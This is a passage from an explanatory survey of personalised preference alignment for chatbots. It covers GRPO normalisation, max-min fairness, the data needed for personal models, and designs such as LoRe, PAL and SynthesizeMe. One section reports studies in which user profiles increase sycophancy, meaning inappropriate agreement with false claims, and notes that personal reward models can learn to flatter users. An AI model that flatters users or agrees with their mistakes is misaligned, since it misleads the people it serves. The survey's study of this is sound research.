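Policy training can also serve some groups poorly even when every score reflects the right user's taste. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, trace this to a step in GRPO, a widely used training method. GRPO generates several answers to each prompt and scores them. It then subtracts the average score from each score and divides the result by the scores' standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive result more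 likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Wang and colleagues argue that this favours users who are easy to please. If a program normalised scores across a batch of mixed users, a minority whose answers typically score 0.3 would nearly always get lower normalised scores than a majority whose answers typically score 0.8. But their formula only groups answers for the same user and prompt, so a constant difference between users cancels out, as their appendix shows.

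Dividing scores by their standard deviation doesn't cancel the effect of noise. Suppose answers differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 affects every score. If a majority user's score rises by 1 for each unit of quality, an answer one unit better than average gets a training signal of 1/√1.25, or 0.89. If a minority user's score rises by only 0.25, the signal is 0.25/√0.3125, or 0.45. The same improvement in quality therefore counts for half as much for the minority user, and noise counts for more.

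Personalized GRPO addresses this by comparing each score with the historical average and spread for the user's cluster. For example, if a cluster's historical average is 0.3 and four new answers score 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, standard GRPO discourages the first two because they fall below the four answers' average of 0.425. Personalized GRPO encourages all four because they all score above 0.3. The long history also gives a steadier estimate of the spread than four answers can, but it doesn't make the scores themselves less noisy.

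The main test used the viewing histories of about 6,000 real people in the MovieLens dataset. A language model read a description of a user and the films they had watched, then predicted which of four films the user watched next.

| Training method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO normalised by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
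| Variational preference learning, which infers a hidden taste for each user | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalized GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Personalized GRPO raised accuracy by nearly four points but narrowed the gap between clusters by only about one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to be a general improvement, and the results are weak evidence that standard GRPO had been suppressing minorities in particular. Wang and colleagues also formed the clusters from age, gender and occupation, so the groups needn't have had different tastes in film, let alone opposite ones. Still, when they assigned people to clusters at random, the improvement disappeared, which shows that the clusters contained some useful information. (Elsewhere they report accuracies of 65.8% and 63.8% for what appears to be the same comparison, without explaining the difference.)

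The third row shows that a high average accuracy can hide large differences between groups of users. Variational preference learning came within half a point of the highest accuracy but nearly doubled the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters.

Better normalisation can't help Karl if the scores come from a population model, because blunt answers would still score badly whatever the program compared them with. In the MovieLens test, by contrast, the score depended on what each user had watched, and the policy received a description of that user.

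### If minority users leave

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that groups whose choices appear more often in the data have more influence on training, even if a smaller group chooses just as consistently. If poor answers drive minority users away, their influence should fall further with each round of training.

In the 80/20 example, suppose 30% of the remaining minority users and 5% of the remaining majority users leave before each new round. After five rounds, the minority has shrunk from 20% of users to 5%. As in the earlier calculation, overall accuracy rises to 86% although the model is no better for anyone. A developer could easily mistake the loss of dissatisfied users for progress.

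The departure rates here are invented. Chakraborty and colleagues used simulated users in their experiments, and Wang and colleagues used fixed records of past behaviour, so neither could measure whether users leave. Wang and colleagues do cite research on recommender systems in which pooling feedback amplified the majority's preferences and reduced diversity. But real chatbot users have options that simulated users lack. Karl, for example, might stay and type "be brief and blunt" at the start of every conversation, which takes some effort but keeps his choices in the data.

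If minority users leave, those who remain could also be worse off, even if the developer later builds personal models. *PAFO* (2026) reports that several kinds of personal model are markedly less accurate for users whose preferences are rare in the training data, because these users supply few examples.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a fix that keeps a single policy. Their method first sorts users into groups without group labels. It assigns each user to whichever of several preference models best predicts their choices, refits each model to its assigned users, and repeats. In their test with two groups, every user was in the right group after four rounds. The policy then trains on the scores of whichever group is currently worst off, to maximise the minimum score across groups (a max-min rule).

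In the 80/20 example, a user is satisfied when the policy serves the answer they would have picked. A policy that serves the concise answer with probability q satisfies majority users with probability 0.1 + 0.8q and minority users with probability 0.9 − 0.8q. The lower of these two probabilities is highest at q = 0.5, where both equal 0.5.

| Policy | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | All users |
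|---|---|---|---|
| Always the concise answer | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Each answer in proportion to group size | 74% | 26% | 64% |
| Max-min: each answer half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Each group's preferred answer | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Under max-min, the minority gains 40 points and the majority, which is four times as large, loses 40. Group size doesn't affect the rule, so a minority of 1% would lead to the same even mix, and overall satisfaction would fall from 89% to 50%. Park and colleagues also describe the von Neumann winner, a policy with at least a 50% chance of being preferred to any other. Here that policy always serves the concise answer, so the minority gains nothing.

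Max-min does much better when a compromise exists. Suppose each group values its favourite answer at 1 and the other group's at 0, but both value a medium-length answer at 0.7. Max-min then serves only the medium answer. Compared with always serving the concise answer, this lowers the average value from 0.8 to 0.7 but raises the minority's value from 0 to 0.7. In the even easier case of the film reviews, the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

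The max-min policy beat the untrained model for all six opposed groups simulated by GPT-4, with win rates from 55% to 60%. But Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained it on equal numbers from each group, so the fair comparison is with the pooled policy trained at 1:1, which had win rates of 52% to 56%. With 50 prompts, most of the differences could be due to chance.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested what happens when the worst-off group is also small. In their version of the film-review experiment, max-min treated the groups roughly equally only when the minority was at least about 20%. A smaller group supplies too few choices to train an accurate preference model of its own, so max-min trains the policy on a poor estimate of that group's taste. Their alternative learns a set of features from everyone's choices and fits only the weights on those features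 separately for each group.

They compared the methods on two further tasks. In one, the majority wanted short film reviews and the minority wanted short, positive ones. In the other, the majority wanted brief solutions to school maths problems and the minority wanted elaborate ones, though both groups gave some weight to correctness. The table gives the minority's average score. If the max-min policy were trained on the groups' true scores, that average would be 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for maths.

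| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Shared features helped most when the minority was small. On the maths problems, where the groups wanted opposite styles, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%. At that size, the minority may have had enough data to train its own model, and sharing features with people of the opposite taste may have constrained what the model could learn.

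Max-min also compares scores between groups, which Bradley–Terry scores don't allow. Adding ten to every score in the minority's model wouldn't change its predictions, but the algorithm would then treat the majority as worse off at every step and train only for them. A developer could avoid this by comparing how much each group has gained over the starting model, or how often each group gets the answer it would pick.

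A max-min policy suits cases where everyone must get the same output, such as a notice for a whole school. It can also make sense when users are anonymous and a bad answer would harm the minority far more than a slightly worse one would harm the majority. The college-application assistant is such a case, though the developer has to judge how serious each harm is because comparisons don't record it. Max-min only spreads the dissatisfaction when tastes are opposed, no compromise answer exists, and the system can find out which answer a user wants.

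## Deciding when to personalise, and for whom

A personal model could give Karl the blunt answers he wants without making Marta's answers worse. It could also learn that a user likes being told that a false belief is true. A choice between two answers doesn't show whether the user made it because of taste, a mistake or a bad day. A developer therefore has to decide which disagreements a personal model should follow, and then whether there is enough data to follow them.

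### Which disagreements to follow

Suppose five users reject the answer that the population model scores higher. The first finds it too long. The second has religious convictions that it doesn't reflect. The third wrongly believes that antibiotics cure flu, which the answer contradicts. The fourth asked for help with something dangerous and got a refusal. The fifth usually likes detail but is in a hurry today. The training data records only that all five picked the other answer.

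The case for following the user is strongest for the first two. Only the user can say whether an answer is too long for them, and a chatbot that answers people separately can shorten one person's answers without affecting anyone else's.

The case for common limits is strongest for the third and fourth. Antibiotics don't work against flu, no matter who asks, and a dangerous answer can hurt people who never used the chatbot. Correcting a mistake can also serve the user's aims, since someone with flu presumably cares more about recovering than about being agreed with.

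The fifth user's haste is a good reason to give a short answer today, but not to keep giving short answers next month. Some passing preferences also conflict with what the user wants in the long run. Kelley and Riedl (2026) wrote 250 scenarios of this kind for *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, such as a person who prefers extreme workouts but needs to build up gradually to avoid injury. A developer could use such conflicts to justify overriding almost any preference, so it is safer to override one only for the sake of goals the user has stated.

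A developer can separate these cases by labelling users' claims. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, use seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, and unverifiable, which covers personal experience. They count agreement as inappropriate only if the claim called for correction, and they also count a strong challenge to a valid claim as a mistake. Their automatic grader agreed with most human labellers on 92% of 299 responses, so a developer who uses it to filter training data should expect it to misjudge about one response in twelve.

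The linear form of a preference model makes it easy to combine personal tastes with common limits. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add handcrafted features for agreed standards such as safety and factual accuracy. Developers could then fix the weights on those features for everyone and let only the other weights vary from person to person. In the earlier example of Marta, Tom, Ines and Karl, nobody's scores for two answers differ by more than 2.5, so a fixed penalty of 5 for a false claim would outweigh each person's tastes.

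### Whether personalised systems agree more with mistakes

Recent studies suggest that telling a chatbot about its user often makes it more agreeable, including when it should disagree. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 language models on 3,298 messages written for invented users, each containing a claim that the model might wrongly endorse. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user had little effect, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so the extra text alone can't explain the increase.

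In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested how language models with access to those real conversations responded to personal dilemmas. They measured agreement by whether the model pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking. A memory profile condensed from the conversations increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

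Kelley and Riedl found more mixed results across nine models. Adding a description of the user made answers more emotionally validating and more hedged, but it didn't systematically increase agreement with wrong answers to factual questions. On requests for personal advice, the models became less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. In debates, they became more open to the user's position. In a ten-round test, one model abandoned its own position more often when the opponent's arguments drew on personal experience.

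Kelley and Riedl drew their descriptions at random, which may explain some of the difference, since mismatched profiles also had little effect in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. But the students' profiles had no particular connection to the dilemmas that Jain and colleagues used, and agreement still rose. Kelley and Riedl also rewrote their dilemmas in neutral language, which may have removed cues that encourage agreement. The size of the problem depends on the model, so developers need to test the one they plan to use.

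These experiments put information about the user into the prompt. A personal preference model learns from the user's choices, so it will reward agreement only if the user tends to choose agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this tendency in pooled data. In Community Alignment, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 15.8% of comparisons and less agreeable in 14.3%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 10.6 in Anthropic's collection of chatbot comparisons. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

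Personal models can learn to flatter users even when the average gap is small. If half the raters liked agreement and half disliked it, the average gap could be close to zero. A population model would then learn almost nothing about agreement, while personal models would learn to flatter the raters who liked it. When fitting personal models, a developer can leave out choices that depend on a false claim, and should test each kind of personal model on messages that contain mistakes before using it.

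### What it is worth to know the user

Once the developer has set aside errors and unsafe requests, the question is how much better the system could do if it knew each user's taste. In the 80/20 example, the game that Barreto and colleagues describe put this at 16 percentage points, all of it from minority users. Their general formula uses z, the probability that a particular user prefers the first of two answers:

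win rate when choosing before the user is known = max(average z, 1 − average z)

win rate when choosing after the user is known = average of max(z, 1 − z)

The second is never smaller than the first. They are equal if all users lean the same way, even if some lean more strongly than others. Any difference comes from users on the minority side, each of whom gains 1 − 2a, where a is the population model's accuracy for them. In the 80/20 example, the difference is 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16.

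The formula also quantifies the difference between a divided audience and an undecided one. If 51% of users pick the first answer with probability 0.9 and 49% pick it with probability 0.1, knowing the user raises the win rate from 51% to 90%. If every user picks the first answer with probability 0.51, knowing the user does not raise the win rate.

Users who mostly agree with the consensus can also gain from personalisation over many pairs of answers, because they are in the minority on some pairs. In the earlier example, Tom disagrees with the population model only about pair 3, but a model with his exact weights would raise his expected accuracy from 68% to 89%.

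### What it costs to learn about the user

A real system has to estimate a user's weights from a limited number of noisy choices. The estimate is good enough to use if its error is smaller than the error of using the consensus.

Take a single feature, and suppose the two answers in every comparison differ by one unit of it. If the user picks one of the answers with probability p, statistical theory gives the information in each comparison as p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The variance of the estimated weight, meaning its average squared error, is about one divided by the total information. When the choices are fairly close to even, that is

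variance of personal estimate ≈ 4/n

for n comparisons. The consensus weight has almost no variance because it comes from a great many choices, but it is wrong for this user by a fixed distance d, so its squared error is d². The personal estimate is better when

4/n < d², or n > 4/d²

| Distance from the consensus | Comparisons needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 64 |
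| 0.1 | 400 |

Halving the distance between a user's tastes and those captured by the shared model quadruples the number of comparisons a personal model needs to outperform it. A personal model will therefore outperform the shared model quickly for someone with very different tastes, but may never do so for someone whose tastes are only slightly unusual.

Only informative comparisons count towards n. A choice between two answers of the same length gives no information about how much the user values length. If the answers differ by two units and the choice is still uncertain, the comparison is as informative as four with a one-unit difference. A choice that the user would make 90% of the time is only about a third as informative as an even one, because p(1 − p) is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

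When several features vary independently, the errors in their estimated weights add up, so for k features the condition becomes n > 4k/d², where d² is now the sum of the squared distances. The table applies this condition to the four users, with three features and differences of about one unit on each.

| User | Accuracy with population model | Accuracy with own weights | Squared distance | Comparisons needed |
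|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 83% | 83% | 0 | Never pays off |
| Tom | 68% | 89% | 0.81 | 15 |
| Ines | 50% | 73% | 2.25 | 6 |
| Karl | 17% | 83% | 5 | 3 |

Ines and Tom would gain about the same from a perfect model, but Ines needs less than half as many comparisons, because her weights are further from the consensus.

The smallest numbers are too low, since 4/n is an approximation for large samples. A user whose true weight is 1 makes the same choice in all four comparisons 29% of the time, and the best-fitting weight is then infinite. Shrinkage prevents infinite estimates. Estimating more features also takes more comparisons. If a user differs from the consensus by 1 on a single feature, a model that estimates 13 separate weights needs 52 comparisons, rather than 4, to be as accurate as the consensus.

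A user's passing moods add error to the estimate of their weight, and more comparisons in the same session can't reduce it. Suppose the weight shifts from session to session with a standard deviation of 0.5 (a variance of 0.25). The estimate's variance is then 4/n plus 0.25 divided by the number of sessions, where n is the total number of comparisons. Forty comparisons in one session give a variance of 0.35, which is low enough to justify personalising only for users whose weight is more than 0.59 from the consensus. Spreading the forty comparisons over eight sessions lowers the variance to 0.13 and the threshold to 0.36.

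The developer doesn't know the true distance d, and noise tends to make the estimated distance larger. On average, the squared distance between a personal estimate and the consensus is d² + 4/n, so the personal estimate should be used only if the squared estimated distance exceeds 8/n. With 25 comparisons, an estimated distance below about 0.57 isn't a good reason to depart from the consensus. This is only a first check before testing the personal model on held-out choices.

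### Who gains and who loses

The people who lose from personalisation are mostly those whom the population model already served well. For example, the population model ranks every pair as Marta's own weights do. By the 4/n approximation, a personal model fitted to 15 of her comparisons, without using the consensus, would rank roughly one pair in six differently from her weights.

The same happens in the 80/20 example if the system asks each user to choose once and then always serves the kind of answer they picked. It identifies the user's taste correctly 90% of the time, so its accuracy for every user is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Accuracy rises from 10% to 82% for minority users, falls from 90% to 82% for majority users, and rises from 74% to 82% overall. After three choices per user, accuracy is 88% for both groups, only about two points below the majority's original 90%.

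One choice is enough here because both groups have strong preferences. If the majority instead picked the concise answer with probability 0.6 and the minority with probability 0.4, the population model would be right 56% of the time overall. A system that relied on one choice from each user would be right only 52% of the time, and it would take 17 choices per user to get above 56%. By the 4/n rule, the personal estimate becomes better after about 10 comparisons for a minority user, but only after about 150 for a majority user. Replacing the population model for everyone at the same time would therefore be a mistake, but the developer could switch each user when the evidence for that user justifies it.

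### When to trust the crowd

Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, studied this trade-off using ratings from 14,000 people who had each rated all 100 jokes in Jester, which Higashi also analysed. They divided the people into communities of 250 and predicted which of two unseen jokes each person would rate higher. The simplest strategy, following the whole crowd, averaged everyone else's ratings. Other strategies used between 5 and 75 of the person's own ratings to find people with similar taste, then gave those people's opinions more weight.

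On average, the whole crowd gave better predictions until the person had rated about 15 jokes. After that, weighting people by similarity or averaging the ten most similar worked better. Strategies that relied mainly on averaging were best for more than four fifths of people with the fewest ratings, but for only about 10% with 75 ratings.

The best time to switch depended on a person's average correlation with everyone else and on how much those correlations varied. The average correlation had a mean of 0.11. The whole crowd predicted more than 70% of choices correctly for people with high correlations, but did worse than chance for people with negative ones. Variation mattered because it is worth finding out who shares your taste if some people do and others don't, but careful weighting achieves little if everyone resembles you to about the same degree. People with high average correlations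 and little variation never benefited from switching.

In statistical terms, predicting a person's ratings from the whole crowd has bias but no variance, because the prediction ignores that person's own ratings. Copying the single most similar person has less bias but the most variance, because a few shared ratings don't reliably show who is most similar. Copying one person was almost never the best strategy for anyone.

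The worse-than-chance result needs some caution because Analytis and colleagues calculated each person's correlations from all 100 jokes, including the ones they used for testing. If someone's careless ratings happened to run against the crowd's, those ratings would produce both a negative correlation and a low score. The comparison at about 15 jokes doesn't have this problem, because it averages over everyone. Fifteen isn't a universal number, though, because these strategies use other people's ratings of the same jokes, while a chatbot usually has to judge answers that nobody has rated.

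### More raters or more comparisons

A developer also has to decide how to spend a fixed budget for collecting comparisons. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's average penalty in the training data can be from its average penalty across the whole population of users. With m raters who each make n comparisons, the difference is at most

(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))]

- W is the variation in the penalty between one comparison and another by the same user, averaged over users.
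- B is the variation between users in their average penalty. It is large if the model suits some people and fails others.
- g is ln(2/δ), where δ is the chance that the bound fails.

The penalty is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. More comparisons per rater reduce W/n but do not change B. Even with unlimited data from 100 people, we can't tell how the model would do for kinds of people who aren't among them. More raters reduce the whole expression, roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

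Suppose W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 5%. In each of the first three rows of the table, the total number of comparisons is 10,000.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |

The bound measures how well the training data represent the population, not how well an individual's weights can be estimated. Asking each rater only once gives the best bound, but a single comparison per person can't distinguish a divided audience from an undecided one, and Tom needs about 15 comparisons before a personal model is worth using.

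Barreto and colleagues deal with this by separating two kinds of data. They use comparisons from many raters to learn which features matter to people in general. A new user then supplies a few comparisons, which the system uses only to estimate that user's weights on those features. Each rater still needs to supply more than one comparison, or the features can't reflect differences between raters.

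Recruitment costs also favour collecting more than one comparison per rater. If recruiting a rater costs as much as c comparisons, the bound's main term is smallest at n = √(cW/B) comparisons per rater. With the values above and c = 25, n is 10.

A second version of the bound covers a model chosen because it fits the training data best. It replaces g with a larger number that grows with the logarithm of the variety of models being considered. Personal models are more varied than population models, so they need more data to reach the same bound. If all users have the same preferences, personalising brings no benefit in return for the extra data, and Barreto and colleagues conclude that a population model is then often the better choice. If users disagree, the best personal model can have a lower penalty than any population model, which may justify the extra data.

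### Whether the users are diverse enough

Even a large pool of raters can fail to reveal a feature that matters to someone outside it. If nobody in the pool cares about jokes, the model can't learn from their choices to recognise a good one, and a personal weight won't help Ines.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) tries to turn this idea into an exact condition for success. The system in the theorem serves a fixed set of users, learns shared features and personal weights from their choices, and refits them as more choices arrive. Its regret in each interaction is the difference in value, by the user's own standards, between the best answer and the one it ranks first. The system succeeds if its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, and fails if total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. At the logarithmic rate, total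 regret doubles between the thousandth interaction and the millionth.

Kang's condition is that the users' weights together cover every direction in which an error in the learned features could change someone's best answer. Weights that cover all directions are sufficient. This diversity is different from disagreement. Marta and Karl have exactly opposite weights on length and bluntness, so their arrows lie along one line and cover only one direction. Marta and Tom agree about which end of each scale is better, but they give the scales different relative weights, so their arrows cover both directions. Ines adds the third direction.

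The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Every user's score is linear in the same features, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two answers.
- The set of models that the system considers contains the true one, is closed and bounded, and has scores that change continuously with the parameters.
- Every user has a single best answer to each prompt, which beats all others by at least a fixed margin.

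Kang states that, under these assumptions, the diversity condition is both sufficient and necessary for bounded regret. If the condition holds, regret is bounded for a simple system that always fits the past choices as well as possible and favours the answers it currently scores highest. If it fails, regret must grow logarithmically for a broad class of learning methods.

It is doubtful that the diversity condition is necessary, because the other assumptions seem to guarantee it. For regret to keep growing, two possible sets of features and weights must lead to almost identical choices but give some user different best answers. Within a closed and bounded set of models, almost identical choices imply almost identical scores. But if every best answer leads by a fixed margin, a tiny change in scores can't change which answer is best. Kang's own theorem about learning from previously collected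 data supports this objection. Under that theorem, which doesn't assume diversity, any model with substantial regret fits the expected choices worse by at least a fixed amount.

The simulations leave this question open. In the main simulation, Kang ran the system for 400,000 rounds with ten users who met the condition, and regret levelled off early. That result fits the claim that the condition is sufficient, but it doesn't show what happens when the condition fails.

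A developer also can't use the theorem to decide when a new user is worth personalising for, because it covers only users who were there from the start. Its fixed margin excludes people who are nearly indifferent between two answers, and such people are common in practice. The more useful lesson is that to learn features for personal models, a developer needs to recruit raters who care about different things. Adding more people who differ in only one respect won't provide that variety.

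### A decision table

The table combines the size, sign and stability of a disagreement with the amount of data from the user. "Too few" means fewer comparisons than the break-even number, which is 4k/d² for a model with k personal weights.

| Disagreement with the consensus | Too few comparisons | Enough comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Very small (distance below 0.25) | Population model | Population model, unless a personal one clearly predicts new choices better |
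| Moderate, with the same signs | Population model | Personal weights |
| About features that the population model lacks | Population model, which is harmless on average but no help | Add the features, then fit personal weights |
| Opposite on one feature, but in agreement overall | Population model, and ask the user about that feature | A personal weight on that feature |
| Opposite overall, and stable across sessions | Stop selecting answers by the population scores and ask the user what they want | Personal model, after confirming the reversal on new prompts |
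| Changes from session to session | Follow the current request | Follow the current request, without carrying it over to later sessions |
| Based on a factual error, or a request for something unsafe | Common limits | Common limits |

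## Building a model that can represent an opposite taste

A personal model can help Karl only if it can rank answers in the opposite order from the population model. Some published designs cannot do this, or can do it only if enough people in the training data share his taste. Others can, but they pull the models of users with few comparisons strongly towards the average, so Karl's model may keep the majority's order long after he has started to contradict it.

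### The sign of a weight

Most personal models compute a few shared scores for every answer and combine them using weights that belong to the user. In the simplest case there is one shared score, s, and each user has one weight, w:

user's score for A − user's score for B = w × (s_A − s_B)

If w can't be negative, the left side never has the opposite sign to s_A − s_B, so the model can't reverse the shared order for anyone. The best it can do for Karl is w = 0, which makes it indifferent. The developer can either allow negative weights or add −s as a second shared score with its own non-negative weight:

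a × s + b × (−s) = (a − b) × s

Since a − b can be any number, both fixes allow the same set of models.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. With one shared score, every user's weight is therefore 1, and everyone gets the same population model. Eldagla and colleagues found that such a model was right 51% of the time on simulated users with conflicting tastes, compared with 89% for a model whose weight could be positive or negative.

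Requiring non-negative weights matters less when there are more shared scores. With signed weights, two shared scores can cover every combination of tastes for length and bluntness. Non-negative weights need three, such as arrows 120° apart. With more features, non-negative weights still need only one extra score. But training determines where the arrows point, and it will place one on Karl's side only if that noticeably lowers the average penalty. Even though Bose and colleagues count every user equally, regardless of how many comparisons each supplied, users with Karl's taste make up only 2% of the average if they are one in fifty. One of their tests couldn't expose this weakness, because they created its simulated users by mixing ten existing preference models with non-negative weights.

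*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) builds on the same method but allows negative weights. Among its simulated raters, the typical weight on equality is −1.0 for sixteenth-century traditionalists and +1.2 for twenty-first-century progressives, so a single equality score can serve both groups only if weights can be negative.

Flipping the sign of a shared score and of every user's weight on it leaves all predictions unchanged, as with the signed weights of Liu and colleagues. A negative weight on one score is therefore no evidence that a user's taste is reversed. To test for that, the developer has to combine all of the user's weights into a single direction and compare it with the consensus.

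### What each design needs from a new user

| Design | A new user supplies | The system then | It can represent Karl if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 10–20 comparisons | Fits a few personal weights | Weights can be negative, or some mixture of shared scores points his way |
| Clusters | Enough comparisons to identify a cluster | Assigns the user to one of several complete models | One cluster shares his taste |
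| Ideal points | 10–20 comparisons | Places the user among a few typical users | His ideal lies between theirs |
| Examples in context | Past choices, included with every request | Infers the user's taste without retraining | It has learned to follow examples that contradict the majority |
| Written description | 5–15 comparisons | Writes a profile for a language model that acts as judge | The judge follows the profile even when most people would disagree |

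In the shared-features design, Bose and colleagues start with a pretrained preference model that represents each answer as a long list of numbers. Training learns a small set of weighted sums of those numbers, called the shared scores, and how much weight each training user gives to each score. A new user's comparisons then determine only that user's weights, as in the method of Barreto and colleagues. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same structure, with weights that can be positive or negative. With 40 comparisons per user, using more than six shared scores helped little.

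Learning the shared scores is harder than fitting a new user's weights. The model multiplies scores by weights, so the result depends on where training starts. To choose a starting point, Shenfeld and colleagues make a table of judgments, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, and use singular value decomposition to approximate it with a few factors. This requires many users to judge the same pairs. PRISM participants had separate conversations, so the researchers used language models to simulate judgments until every prompt had 50. The shared prompts in Community Alignment should suit the method better.

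A cluster model can reverse any judgment because each cluster has its own preference model, but it can still fail for new users. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a clustered version of Li and colleagues' method on summaries of Reddit posts, where a majority of users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. With five clusters, it was right 91% of the time for users in the training data but only 55% of the time for new users, about the same as a model with no personalisation.

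PAL, the method Chen and colleagues propose instead, can score an answer by its distance from the user's ideal point. Suppose length is the only feature, and two users choose between answers of 100 and 500 words. A user whose ideal is 200 words picks the short answer, and one whose ideal is 400 picks the long one. They disagree although neither has a negative weight, because their ideals lie on opposite sides of the midpoint, 300 words. Both would prefer 300 words to 900, but a single weight on length can't represent a user who prefers 300 words to 900 and also 500 to 100.

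PAL builds each user's ideal point from a few prototypes, again with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In the length example, if the prototypes' ideals are 200 and 600 words, the closest ideal PAL can assign to a user who wants 50 words is 200.

Another version of PAL replaces the ideal point with a direction that depends on the prompt. It could represent a person who wants blunt code reviews and gentle medical advice, as long as some mixture of prototypes has that pattern. With two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new user, the larger of two models correctly predicted new users' preferences on the Reddit summaries 92% of the time. The task suited it unusually well because there were exactly two tastes, both based only on length.

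### Learning from examples without retraining

A system can also skip the fitting and put a user's past choices into the model's input. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a simplified transformer, the kind of network that language models use. For each past choice, it multiplies the feature differences between the two answers by +1 or −1, depending on which answer the user chose. It then averages the results and applies the average to a new pair through a conversion learned in training. An opposite taste gives an average with the opposite sign, so this design can represent Karl's taste.

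However, Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted probabilities can stay wrong even with unlimited examples. If pairs differ by one unit of a single feature, a user with weight w produces an average of tanh(w/2), which levels off as w grows. The average is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.91 for a weight of 3. A conversion that is right for a weight of 1 would turn 0.91 into a weight of 1.96. The model would then predict that this user picks their preferred answer 88% of the time, when the true figure is 95%.

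With one feature, the error affects only the model's confidence, but with several it makes strong preferences look too weak compared with mild ones, which can change rankings. If each example pair differs in only one feature, a user with weights of 4 on length and 1 on bluntness seems to care only twice as much about length as about bluntness.

Sun and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough and propose adding response times, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. But their proof covers only a one-layer network with a fixed linear conversion. The limit comes from that network rather than from the choices, since an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same choices would recover the weights, given enough varied comparisons.

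### Turning choices into a written profile

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, describe users in words. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model guesses which of two answers the user picked and explains why. The program discards explanations that came with wrong guesses, then finds the set of remaining explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user.
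2. The language model writes a profile of the user from those explanations.
3. The program selects the past choices that help most with prediction and adds them to the profile.

The guessing step may work badly for reversed users. The language model has no information about the user at that point, so it will probably guess the more popular answer. If it guesses 17% of Karl's choices correctly, ten comparisons will yield about two explanations, both from pairs where he agreed with the majority. His profile would then be based on his least distinctive choices.

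On Chatbot Arena data, the full method raised a 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 57% to 62%, each with a margin of error of about four points. Selected past choices without a profile also gave 62%, while a profile without past choices gave 54%. On PRISM, the full method raised accuracy from 54% to 57%, and past choices alone gave 58%. Adding the written profile to past choices therefore made no measurable improvement for this judge, though the profile did help a smaller judge on Chatbot Arena.

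A preference model of the same size trained on pooled comparisons did better, scoring 71% on Chatbot Arena and 64% on PRISM without any personal information. Adding profiles changed these scores by less than one percentage point.

The test also leaves out some of the best evidence of reversal, because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. If all five favour the long answer and a user picks the short one, the filter removes the pair.

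### When shrinkage keeps a user on the wrong side

Allowing negative weights doesn't help if shrinkage keeps a user's estimate positive. Suppose the average weight on a feature is 0.62 and a new user's true weight is −1. As in the break-even calculation, n comparisons give an estimate with a variance of about 4/n. The developer also assumes that true weights vary between users with a standard deviation of τ. Shrinkage combines the population average and the user's data, giving each a weight of one divided by its variance. If the user's comparisons point to −1, the result is

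estimate = (0.62/τ² − n/4) / (1/τ² + n/4)

The denominator is always positive, so the estimate becomes negative when n/4 exceeds 0.62/τ². For any user whose true weight has the opposite sign to the population average, the condition is

n > 4 × population average / (τ² × size of the true weight)

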